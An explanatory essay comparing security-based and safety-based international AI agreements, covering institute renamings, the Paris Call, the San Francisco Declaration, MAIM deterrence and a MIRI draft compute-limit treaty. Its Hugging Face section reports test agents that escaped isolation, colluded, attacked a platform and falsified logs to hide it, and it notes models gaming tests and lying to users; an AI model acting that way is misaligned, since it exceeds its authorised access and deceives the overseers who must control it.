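# International agreements on AI: building them on security or on safety

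## What AI safety and AI security mean, and what states can sign

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are texts in which governments say how they, or the companies in their territory, will develop and use the technology. Since 2023 governments have tried to write such texts for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They presented the early attempts, beginning with the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, as agreements on safety. From 2025 several governments began to talk more about security, and some people now argue that security gives rival states a better reason to sign. Others want a treaty that limits dangerous development, some would settle for shared technical standards, and some doubt that rivals will bind themselves at all. Part of the disagreement is about what "safety" and "security" mean, since governments use both words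 loosely.

### Two sources of harm

AI safety and AI security differ mainly in where the harm comes from. AI safety means preventing harm from systems that fail or act against their developers' intentions. It includes preventing loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system. AI security means preventing harm by hostile people or states who attack, steal or misuse AI systems.

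Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can calculate from the message. Bob receives a message *m′*, calculates CRC(*m′*) and compares the result with *S*. If noise has changed the message, the two numbers will almost always differ. But the checksum is useless against Eve, who changes the message on purpose and calculates a matching checksum. Against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Noise and Eve both change the message, but Eve requires a different defence because she can adapt to the checksum.

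Similarly, a language model can be fairly safe but quite insecure. Developers train models to behave as intended and to refuse harmful requests. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi and colleagues (2024) accept that this training reduces accidental harm, but point out that it works poorly against people who set out to defeat it. Safety failures and security failures can also cause each other. In Lin and colleagues' examples, a hacker who takes over a self-driving car causes a crash, and a model that relies too readily on its inputs lets an attacker in.

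Misuse is hard to classify as either a safety or a security problem. Lin and colleagues define security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. Under that definition, a terrorist who gets help from a model without having to bypass its safeguards has not attacked the model. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted malicious use among the safety risks, while the British government classed it as a security risk that year. Sorting risks by the source of harm puts misuse under security, because the harm starts with a hostile person, but many official documents put it under safety.

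In Chinese the problem is worse, because one word, *anquan* (安全), covers both ideas. *Shipin anquan* is food safety and *guojia anquan* is national security. Chinese writers can mark the difference, but often only the context shows which is meant, and a translator into English must choose. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a framework for *rengong zhineng anquan*. Its official English title is *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but "AI Security" would have been just as faithful to the characters. So the word "safety" in an English text from Beijing is weak evidence that China cares more about accidents than about attacks. A British or American change from "safety" to "security" can also disappear in the Chinese version.

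### Three things "security" can mean

Even in English, "security" does at least three jobs, and they have different consequences for diplomacy.

AI security can mean protecting models from theft. The most important thing to protect is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run it. Lin and colleagues describe the problem in terms of an asset, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability that lets the adversary in. The adversaries they describe include criminals, malicious insiders and state-sponsored hackers. State-sponsored hacking makes it difficult to build an agreement on protecting models, because the states that would have to sign may also be suspected of theft.

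Officials also use the word "security" for stopping criminals and terrorists from misusing AI. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse when he explained his government's priorities to a parliamentary committee (Kyle, 2025). Governments that distrust each other can still share an interest in this kind of security, because none of them wants a terrorist group to make a pathogen.

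Security can also mean national advantage. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the American testing body the job of assessing "adversary AI systems" and of helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". China can't share that aim, but it could share an interest in keeping instructions for making weapons away from terrorists. The claim that security unites the great powers is therefore much more plausible if "security" refers to preventing misuse than if it refers to national advantage. In practice the meanings are hard to separate because one measure can serve all of them. For example, a company that secures its model weights keeps them from both terrorists and foreign competitors.

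### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 involved both AI safety and AI security. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. Between 11 and 13 July, agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, according to its August technical report, OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Reuters, as cited by the American public broadcaster VOA, reported that the agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

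This was a safety failure, because the agents went beyond the test OpenAI had set them and the isolation meant to contain them failed. No foreign intelligence service or criminal gang was behind it. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

For Hugging Face, the incident was still a security breach, because an outsider had got into its systems without permission. A company in that position has to respond before it knows whether a person intended the intrusion. In an interview with VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided the incidents that governments might report to each other into two groups: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. The July incident belongs in the first group by its cause, but would have looked like an attack to its victim. An agreement that applied only to hostile acts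 could miss it, while one that applied only to accidents would be hard to use in the first days, when nobody can yet say which it was. Governments could be victims too. VOA also reported that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

### New names for the testing institutes

The change of vocabulary is clearest in the names of the government bodies that test advanced models. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and both have since dropped "safety" from the name.

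The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. In the same announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both statements are mostly right, but the institute gained a team on criminal misuse, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus (2025) noted in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that this went back on a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) took the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory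 as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security.

Loss of control stayed on the British agenda. In his letter, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The institute still does safety research under its security name. A year after the renaming, its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI act as intended, had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI's *Blog* for October 2026 includes an inquiry into why Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, pursued an unauthorised attack.

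The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His stated reason was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that innovators should no longer face such limits. Observers disagreed about how much this changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the institute kept its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

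The list of tasks that the U.S. Department of Commerce published for CAISI partly supports both MacKenzie and Carvao, but at least on paper it supports Carvao more. CAISI was to continue testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which supports MacKenzie. But three of the six tasks concern rivals or foreign governments, including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and loss of control is not on the list.

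In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so CAISI changed its name again in October, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but the order, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, applies the term to the same technologies that US law already defines as AI. The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists almost the same tasks as before, with "SI" in place of "AI".

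The American centre's circumstances have changed more than its tasks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, said the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. The report also said the centre had stopped publishing its research. That may be slightly too strong, since NIST lists guidance, issued under the centre's newest name, on preparing for incidents during model training and testing. This subject is close to what went wrong in July, so the American centre's work still covers accidents too.

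Ten governments and institutions, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union but not China, also belong to a joint network. At its launch in San Francisco in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) spoke of "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to evolving priorities and the need for the science of testing to keep pace with the technology. The network's membership and the technical character of its work stayed the same. The new name avoids both "safety" and "security", which may make it easier for members who disagree about those words to stay in the network.

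### What a government takes on when it signs

States can choose among several kinds of agreement, listed below roughly from least to most binding.

A declaration is a text that governments endorse without taking on a legal duty. A government that ignores it may be embarrassed, but it faces no court or penalty. Because endorsement commits governments to little, the wording mostly reflects what they were willing to say together at the time. Kraus found that the 2025 statement on AI by the G7, a group of large advanced economies, did not contain the word "safety", although the group had drawn up a code of conduct with many risk measures two years earlier.

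A company commitment puts no obligation on any state, but it can be more useful than a declaration because it names particular firms and what they will do. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes it as voluntary and "morally binding" and says companies are to set up internal monitoring teams, commission outside assessments and give the audit reports to independent board committees. ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not said how it would check compliance. Such promises can also expire. Kraus gives the example of a 2024 pledge by leading AI companies to protect elections, which lapsed at the end of that year without a successor.

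Confidence-building measures are modest steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities. Hotlines and advance notice of tests are classic examples, and a recent one for AI is the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. States take on a duty to communicate, which is usually political rather than legal. A government can't warn another about an accident it hasn't heard of. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, told VOA that a government first needs rules that make its own companies report serious incidents.

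A technical standard is an agreed method for doing something, such as testing a model or securing the computers that hold it. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish standards, and following one is voluntary until a law, a contract or a government buyer requires it. World Trade Organization rules also oblige members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, except where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country that shapes a standard can therefore influence other countries' regulations without negotiating a treaty, which helps explain why the Commerce Department wants to dominate standard-setting.

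A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law. A state that has signed but not ratified has to do little more than refrain from undermining the treaty's purpose. One such treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, which requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States was among the first to sign, though according to Kraus it sought exemptions for private companies. The convention also lets parties exclude activities that protect their national security interests. So although a treaty is the strongest form of agreement, this one is weakest on national security, where governments now say the danger lies. Ratification also does not by itself let anyone inspect a laboratory, because a treaty provides for verification, or checks that parties are keeping their word,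 only if the negotiators write it in.

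## The case for building agreements on security

Supporters of a security-first approach would start with national security because every government already accepts the job of protecting people from attack. The Council of Europe's convention lets governments leave this subject out. No single author has set out the whole argument, but officials such as Peter Kyle have made parts of it, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives a longer and more warlike version.

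### Why rivals might sign

Governments already have some international duties to prevent attacks. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A promise to keep terrorists from using an AI model to make a pathogen would apply the same duty to a new tool. Developing AI "safely" would be a newer commitment, and governments would first have to agree on what counts as safe.

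Rivals also share some enemies, and neither the United States nor China would gain much by cheating on a promise to keep pathogens from terrorists. A government might get ahead of its rivals by secretly breaking a limit on the size of its models, but secretly letting terrorists use those models would leave it facing better-armed terrorists.

Even if self-interest is enough to motivate each country to protect its own models, an agreement is useful because the danger can come from the least careful country. Suppose ten countries have dangerous models, and each has a 2% chance per year of letting one fall into terrorist hands. If these risks are independent, the chance of it happening somewhere is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18% per year. Eliminating one country's risk lowers the total only to about 17%, while halving the risk in all ten lowers it to below 10%. The numbers are invented, but the example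 shows why a government might care about its rivals' precautions as well as its own.

The argument is stronger for pathogens than for hacking. A government may tolerate a criminal gang that hacks only foreigners, but a virus released abroad could spread to its own population.

Security ministries also have money and authority that most AI regulators lack. The American testing centre gets $10 million a year, while the US defence budget is more than $800 billion. Some testing also requires classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon, for example, testers have to know which details matter, and governments keep many of those secret.

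Governments can agree on security without agreeing on whether AI could escape human control. A government that finds the idea absurd can still agree to isolate test systems, monitor who has access to a model and report break-ins. If the idea turns out to be right, those measures will still help, since barriers against hackers can also contain an AI agent. But guarding a model doesn't make it behave as its developers intended, and a company could keep every security pledge while training a system it can't control.

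### What four possible pledges would require

Supporters of this approach have several pledges to choose from, and some would be much harder to agree on than others.

One security agreement would protect model weights from theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand the best-equipped states. They thought companies could not yet reach the highest level and would need help from security agencies to do so.

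A government could promise to make its companies reach one of these levels, or it could promise not to steal other countries' weights. Promising to guard weights takes little trust, because strong security is useful whatever a rival does, but promising not to steal them takes a lot, because governments usually deny their spying. Neither promise would limit access to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

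Keeping biological and cyber capabilities from terrorists and criminals would take more technical work. Governments would have to agree on tests for dangerous capabilities and on what a company must do when its model has them. For example, the company might have to offer them only to customers whose identity it has checked. Biology is probably the easier case, because nearly all states have renounced biological weapons and so would give up little. Hacking is harder because defenders need models that can find flaws in software, and the major powers hack each other. Those powers might agree to deny this capability to criminals, but they would want to keep it themselves.

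A pledge to spare critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, would restrict what states do to each other. In 2015 UN members endorsed a voluntary norm against hacking that damages such infrastructure in breach of international law. An AI version would have to cover agents that a state releases and then can't recall. Victims would also need to know who attacked them, which can be hard in the first days, as it was in the Hugging Face incident. The existing norm has not created much trust. The United States has since accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in its infrastructure networks, which China denies.

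A promise to warn other governments of incidents would leave every government free to build what it likes. It would require a shared scale of severity, officials who can answer at any hour and national rules that make companies report incidents to their own governments first. But a warning can reveal a lot. A rival who learns that a model broke out of a test also learns what the model can do and where its developer's defences failed.

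Rivals could most plausibly agree to the pledges on biological misuse and incident warnings. A ban on stealing model weights or attacking infrastructure would matter more to their relations, but it would require them to give up activities that their intelligence services and armed forces value.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France tried to get governments and AI companies to support a single text. About 50 people attended his meeting, at the Élysée Palace or by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes it as a continuation of talks between political and business leaders at the G7 summit in Évian in June.

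Macron calls the result the Paris Call for AI Security. The official English version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), has both words in its title, while the French has only *sécurité*, which can mean either (*sécurité routière* is road safety). So the French title doesn't prove that Macron preferred security to safety, and the text deals with both.

The signatories made three groups of promises, according to the full text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026):

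- **Testing.** Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will concentrate on misuse, including cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on misaligned or increasingly autonomous models, including loss of control. They will publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format.
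- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also build ways to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Governments recognise that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.
- **Warning.** The parties will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

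The strength of these promises varies. Developers plainly committed to shutdown mechanisms, but they will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, but did not promise a particular remedy. On incidents, the parties saw value in stronger reporting arrangements and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they did not commit to setting one up.

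The Paris Call covers misuse and incident warnings. The signatories did not promise to protect weights from theft or not to attack each other's infrastructure. They mostly agreed on what companies should do and how governments should help, and left out what governments do to one another.

The list of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society groups. The Dutch copy, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. According to dpa-AFX, Macron told a UN summit in Barbados by video on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. If his count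 is right, nine more national leaders had joined since the Dutch list.

Even the statement's wording differed between countries' copies at first. The French and Dutch copies include verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian copy omits it. This may be a slip, as the Canadian page described the statement as still "being updated". With a treaty, negotiators would have had to settle the text before anyone signed.

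*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 10 November, lists the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among those who took part, but reports that neither of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, had signed. Google and Meta had not signed either. On this evidence, putting security in the call's title did little to bring the United States and China together.

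Macron's appeal on security may not have attracted more countries than other appeals. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that on 21 September leaders from more than twenty countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. France did not sign that call. The comparison is rough, because Macron also wanted specific promises from companies, but it does not support the idea that governments sign more readily when the subject is security.

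CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out that the French communiqué included no timetable or sanctions. The article also reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had stressed that states could oversee models in different ways. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, so the promises may still become more detailed.

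To give the call some force, Macron argued in Barbados that agreeing to its principles should be a condition for market access. This could pressure Google, Meta, and Chinese companies that sell abroad, whether or not their governments sign.

France could not do this alone, because the European Union sets the rules for the single market. Regulators would also have to turn phrases such as "where appropriate and proportionate" into requirements that a company can pass or fail. Otherwise a company could accept the principles, keep its customers and change nothing. The United States would probably object too, since its testing centre already guards against foreign regulation of American technology. As of late November 2026, market access was Macron's proposal and not a commitment in the Paris text.

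### A security agreement that Washington did sign

Six days after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

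The declaration is about protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) quotes the signatories' concern about "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" that would give someone a military, intelligence or economic advantage over them. The signatories also promised to protect critical infrastructure, meaning the energy, transport and digital networks that AI depends on. This is very different from promising not to attack other countries' hospitals and power grids.

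The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American programme to secure the supply chains for AI. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) says the programme aims to build a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts the membership after the June summit at 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Critics call the programme non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but Bean thinks it is the best-placed group of its kind.

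Britain's decisions fit the security-first argument quite well. In February 2025 it declined to sign the Paris summit's broad statement on AI, partly because it thought the statement dealt too little with national security. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that Britain did sign a cybersecurity agreement at the same summit. In November 2026 it signed both the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration.

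An agreement on security can therefore attract governments that find a broad text on AI too vague. But the San Francisco signatories share an interest in keeping technology from hostile states, and Pax Silica was built to compete with China, so such an agreement is a poor model for one that China would sign.

### *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper recommends that states compete in AI, keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other "rogue actors", and deter each other from trying to dominate the world with it. The last two recommendations, non-proliferation and deterrence, matter most here, and both come from nuclear strategy.

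To prevent proliferation, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments treat advanced AI chips somewhat like nuclear weapons material. Governments would license sales, track where the chips go and require features that make smuggled chips harder to use. Companies would protect their model weights from theft, including by their own employees, and build safeguards against misuse into their models. Rival powers have reason to take part because terrorists threaten all of them.

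Parts of this plan could become an international agreement fairly easily. Others, such as tracking chips, would be harder to agree on, because tracking helps against terrorists but also helps the United States keep chips from China. The Chinese government could want to stop terrorists and still see chip tracking as an attempt to hold China back.

For deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. They argue that if one state tries to build an AI far beyond human ability, its rivals have reason to stop the project. If the state succeeds, it might be able to dominate them, and if it loses control of the system, the result might be a disaster for everyone. The rivals don't need to agree on which outcome is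 more likely.

Rival states could begin by spying on an AI project and secretly sabotaging it. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling systems or nearby power plants, and finally bomb the data centre. A state that expects this response has less reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think that something like this arrangement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already exists, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they suggest that states explain how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and eventually allow inspections.

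The reception was mixed. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that governments could rely on sabotage to work and feared that threats of preventive attack would make a crisis more dangerous. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold warned that a state might miss a breakthrough that came from better algorithms, without a conspicuous new data centre, or might mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and attack it.

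Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that rivals can learn a great deal about AI projects through espionage, and that deterrence can work without perfect information or perfectly clear limits.

That is a reasonable answer for very large projects, which are hard to hide. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss, whereas MAIM requires it to act beforehand, on a guess about what a rival's project will become, and a wrong guess could start a war.

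MAIM also conflicts with the pledge to spare infrastructure, because a government can't credibly promise to leave power plants alone while threatening to shut down those that supply a rival's data centres. So although *Superintelligence Strategy* combines non-proliferation with deterrence, negotiators of a security agreement would do better to adopt non-proliferation without deterrence.

### What the word "security" can do

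Critics of the security-first approach worry that governments behave differently once they call something a security matter. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this idea, called securitisation theory, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a leader declares that something threatens the survival of the state, or of something else people value, and claims the right to respond with extraordinary measures, such as secrecy or the suspension of normal rules. This is only a "securitising move" until an audience, such as the public or parliament, accepts it. Buzan and his colleagues generally thought governments should deal with problems through ordinary politics when they can.

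If the theory holds for AI, officials may classify test results, shut out independent researchers and take drastic action with little debate. One sign of this is that the American testing centre has reportedly stopped publishing its research. Bombing a data centre, the last resort under MAIM, would be an extreme example of drastic action.

However, Britain's AI Security Institute still publishes safety research, and the Paris signatories promised to publish test results and protect whistleblowers. How much they publish will depend on how they interpret "non-sensitive", since a government that defines sensitive information broadly could keep nearly everything secret. Still, neither the Paris Call nor the San Francisco Declaration gives anyone emergency powers, so in the theory's terms the signatories have made at most a securitising move.

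Calling a problem a security matter can also have advantages. In 2000 the UN Security Council passed a resolution on HIV/AIDS as a possible risk to stability and security. Elbe (2006), in *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?*, thought that treating the disease this way could bring it more attention and money. But he warned that it could also give soldiers and intelligence services a larger role at the expense of civil society, and favour treatment for the armed forces and elites over other patients. AI negotiators face a similar trade-off, though they could reduce the danger by giving civilian bodies control of testing and making publication the normal practice.

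### Accidents, rights and poorer countries

A security agenda may also leave out some risks. Accidents are the easiest to include, and the Paris signatories did so by including loss of control. The San Francisco Declaration, which covers theft and supply chains, shows how easily governments can omit accidents when they concentrate on hostile states.

Rights got less protection in Paris, where the signatories made no promises about discrimination, privacy or surveillance. Supporters can reply that one agreement need not do everything, and that the Council of Europe's convention already deals with rights. That is a fair point, but officials have limited time and money, and Britain's institute set bias aside when it put "security" in its name. Security agencies also use surveillance, so people who worry about it have good reason to want other ministries involved.

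Many poorer countries are concerned about AI and want the means to protect themselves. At the UN's annual gathering in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 23 November, Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called protections against AI risks fragmented and asked governments there to begin talks on a common framework, which he wanted them to develop within a year, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

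Participants also proposed regional pools of processors to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing appeal urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' ability to build and manage AI. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that can't understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people, according to 谭's Chinese-language report from the summit, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026).

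Mottley's point fits the security argument. If the least careful country can put everyone at risk, so can a country that wants to be careful but can't afford to test a model or investigate an attack. Richer countries would then have a selfish reason to pay for those skills. The Paris signatories recognised that the international testing network could make evaluation methods more accessible in different regions, but they promised no money or computing power for it.

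## The case for a treaty that limits dangerous AI development

Even a well-guarded model can fail to behave as its developers intended. Supporters of a treaty on AI development think nobody yet knows how to prevent this in a very capable system, so they want governments to stop, or at least slow, the work that leads to such systems.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed version of this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a full draft treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take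 decades.

### Why restraint might serve every state

The argument begins with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A model's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of weights or more. The result often works well, but nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. Scher and colleagues point out that developers haven't solved much easier problems, and expect harder ones in more capable systems, when people might not be able to recover from a mistake. Despite developers' efforts, users can still trick current models into producing harmful output, and the models sometimes exploit flaws in their tests or lie to users.

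A stolen weapon mainly threatens the thief's enemies, but a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten the country that built it as well as its rivals. A state that refrains from building such a system therefore protects both itself and its rivals.

Suppose two states can each try to build superintelligence. A state that succeeds gains *W*, but with probability *p* the system escapes control and both states lose *C*. If its rival is holding back, a state that builds can expect (1 − *p*)*W* − *pC*, while a state that also holds back gets 0. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *C*). If the loss is nine times as large as the gain, this threshold is 10%.

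If a rival is going to build anyway, a state that holds back still faces the risk of catastrophe, and it also loses the race if the rival keeps control of its system. The state therefore does better to build too, unless a second project would add a lot to the danger. So two governments may race even if both think the risk is too high, because neither trusts the other to stop.

This is why verification takes up so much of the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues also doubt that a partial halt would last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

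Security measures are still useful, because a ban on training a dangerous model does little good if thieves can copy one that already exists. Scher and colleagues list better security for AI projects among the things governments could do now. They also expect a halt to reduce misuse, mass unemployment and the danger of war between states that fear each other's AI, and they hope these benefits would attract governments that don't worry much about loss of control.

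### The MIRI draft

The United States and China would lead a coalition that Scher and colleagues hope nearly every state would join. At first the two countries would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would keep registers, monitor training and propose changes to the limits from day to day, and either country could veto the body's decisions. Other states could take part in debates if the council invited them.

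Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its approach to nuclear technology. Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

The draft's main limits apply to training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Anyone could do a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without permission. For a larger run, the developer would have to provide its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing.

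The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. It would limit post-training (further training of a finished model) to 10²³ FLOP, including any new training of models that existed before the treaty.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set these limits low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had passed that maximum by mid-2025. Companies could keep offering those models to the public, but developers could not train larger successors. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities rather than their training compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

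To enforce the limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. They would have to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. It would also cover a cluster's memory, and it would treat chips in different buildings as one cluster if a fast enough network connects them.

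Each government would have 120 days to move these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types and quantities, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

### What sixteen chips could do

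A cluster of exactly 16 H100s would stay off the register, so the limit on training works only if such a cluster would take impractically long to reach it. The draft rates one H100 at 989 trillion operations per second when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, the chip is about twice as fast, at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose the owner uses 8-bit numbers, runs the cluster day and night, and gets 50% of the maximum speed out of it:

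16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 731 days

So the cluster would need two years to reach the training limit, or four with 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic, and a real project would probably lose some time to breakdowns and failed attempts.

The same calculation gives the times for the two lower thresholds:

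| Compute | Rule above this amount | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers need approval and monitoring | About 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of a finished model | About 73 days |
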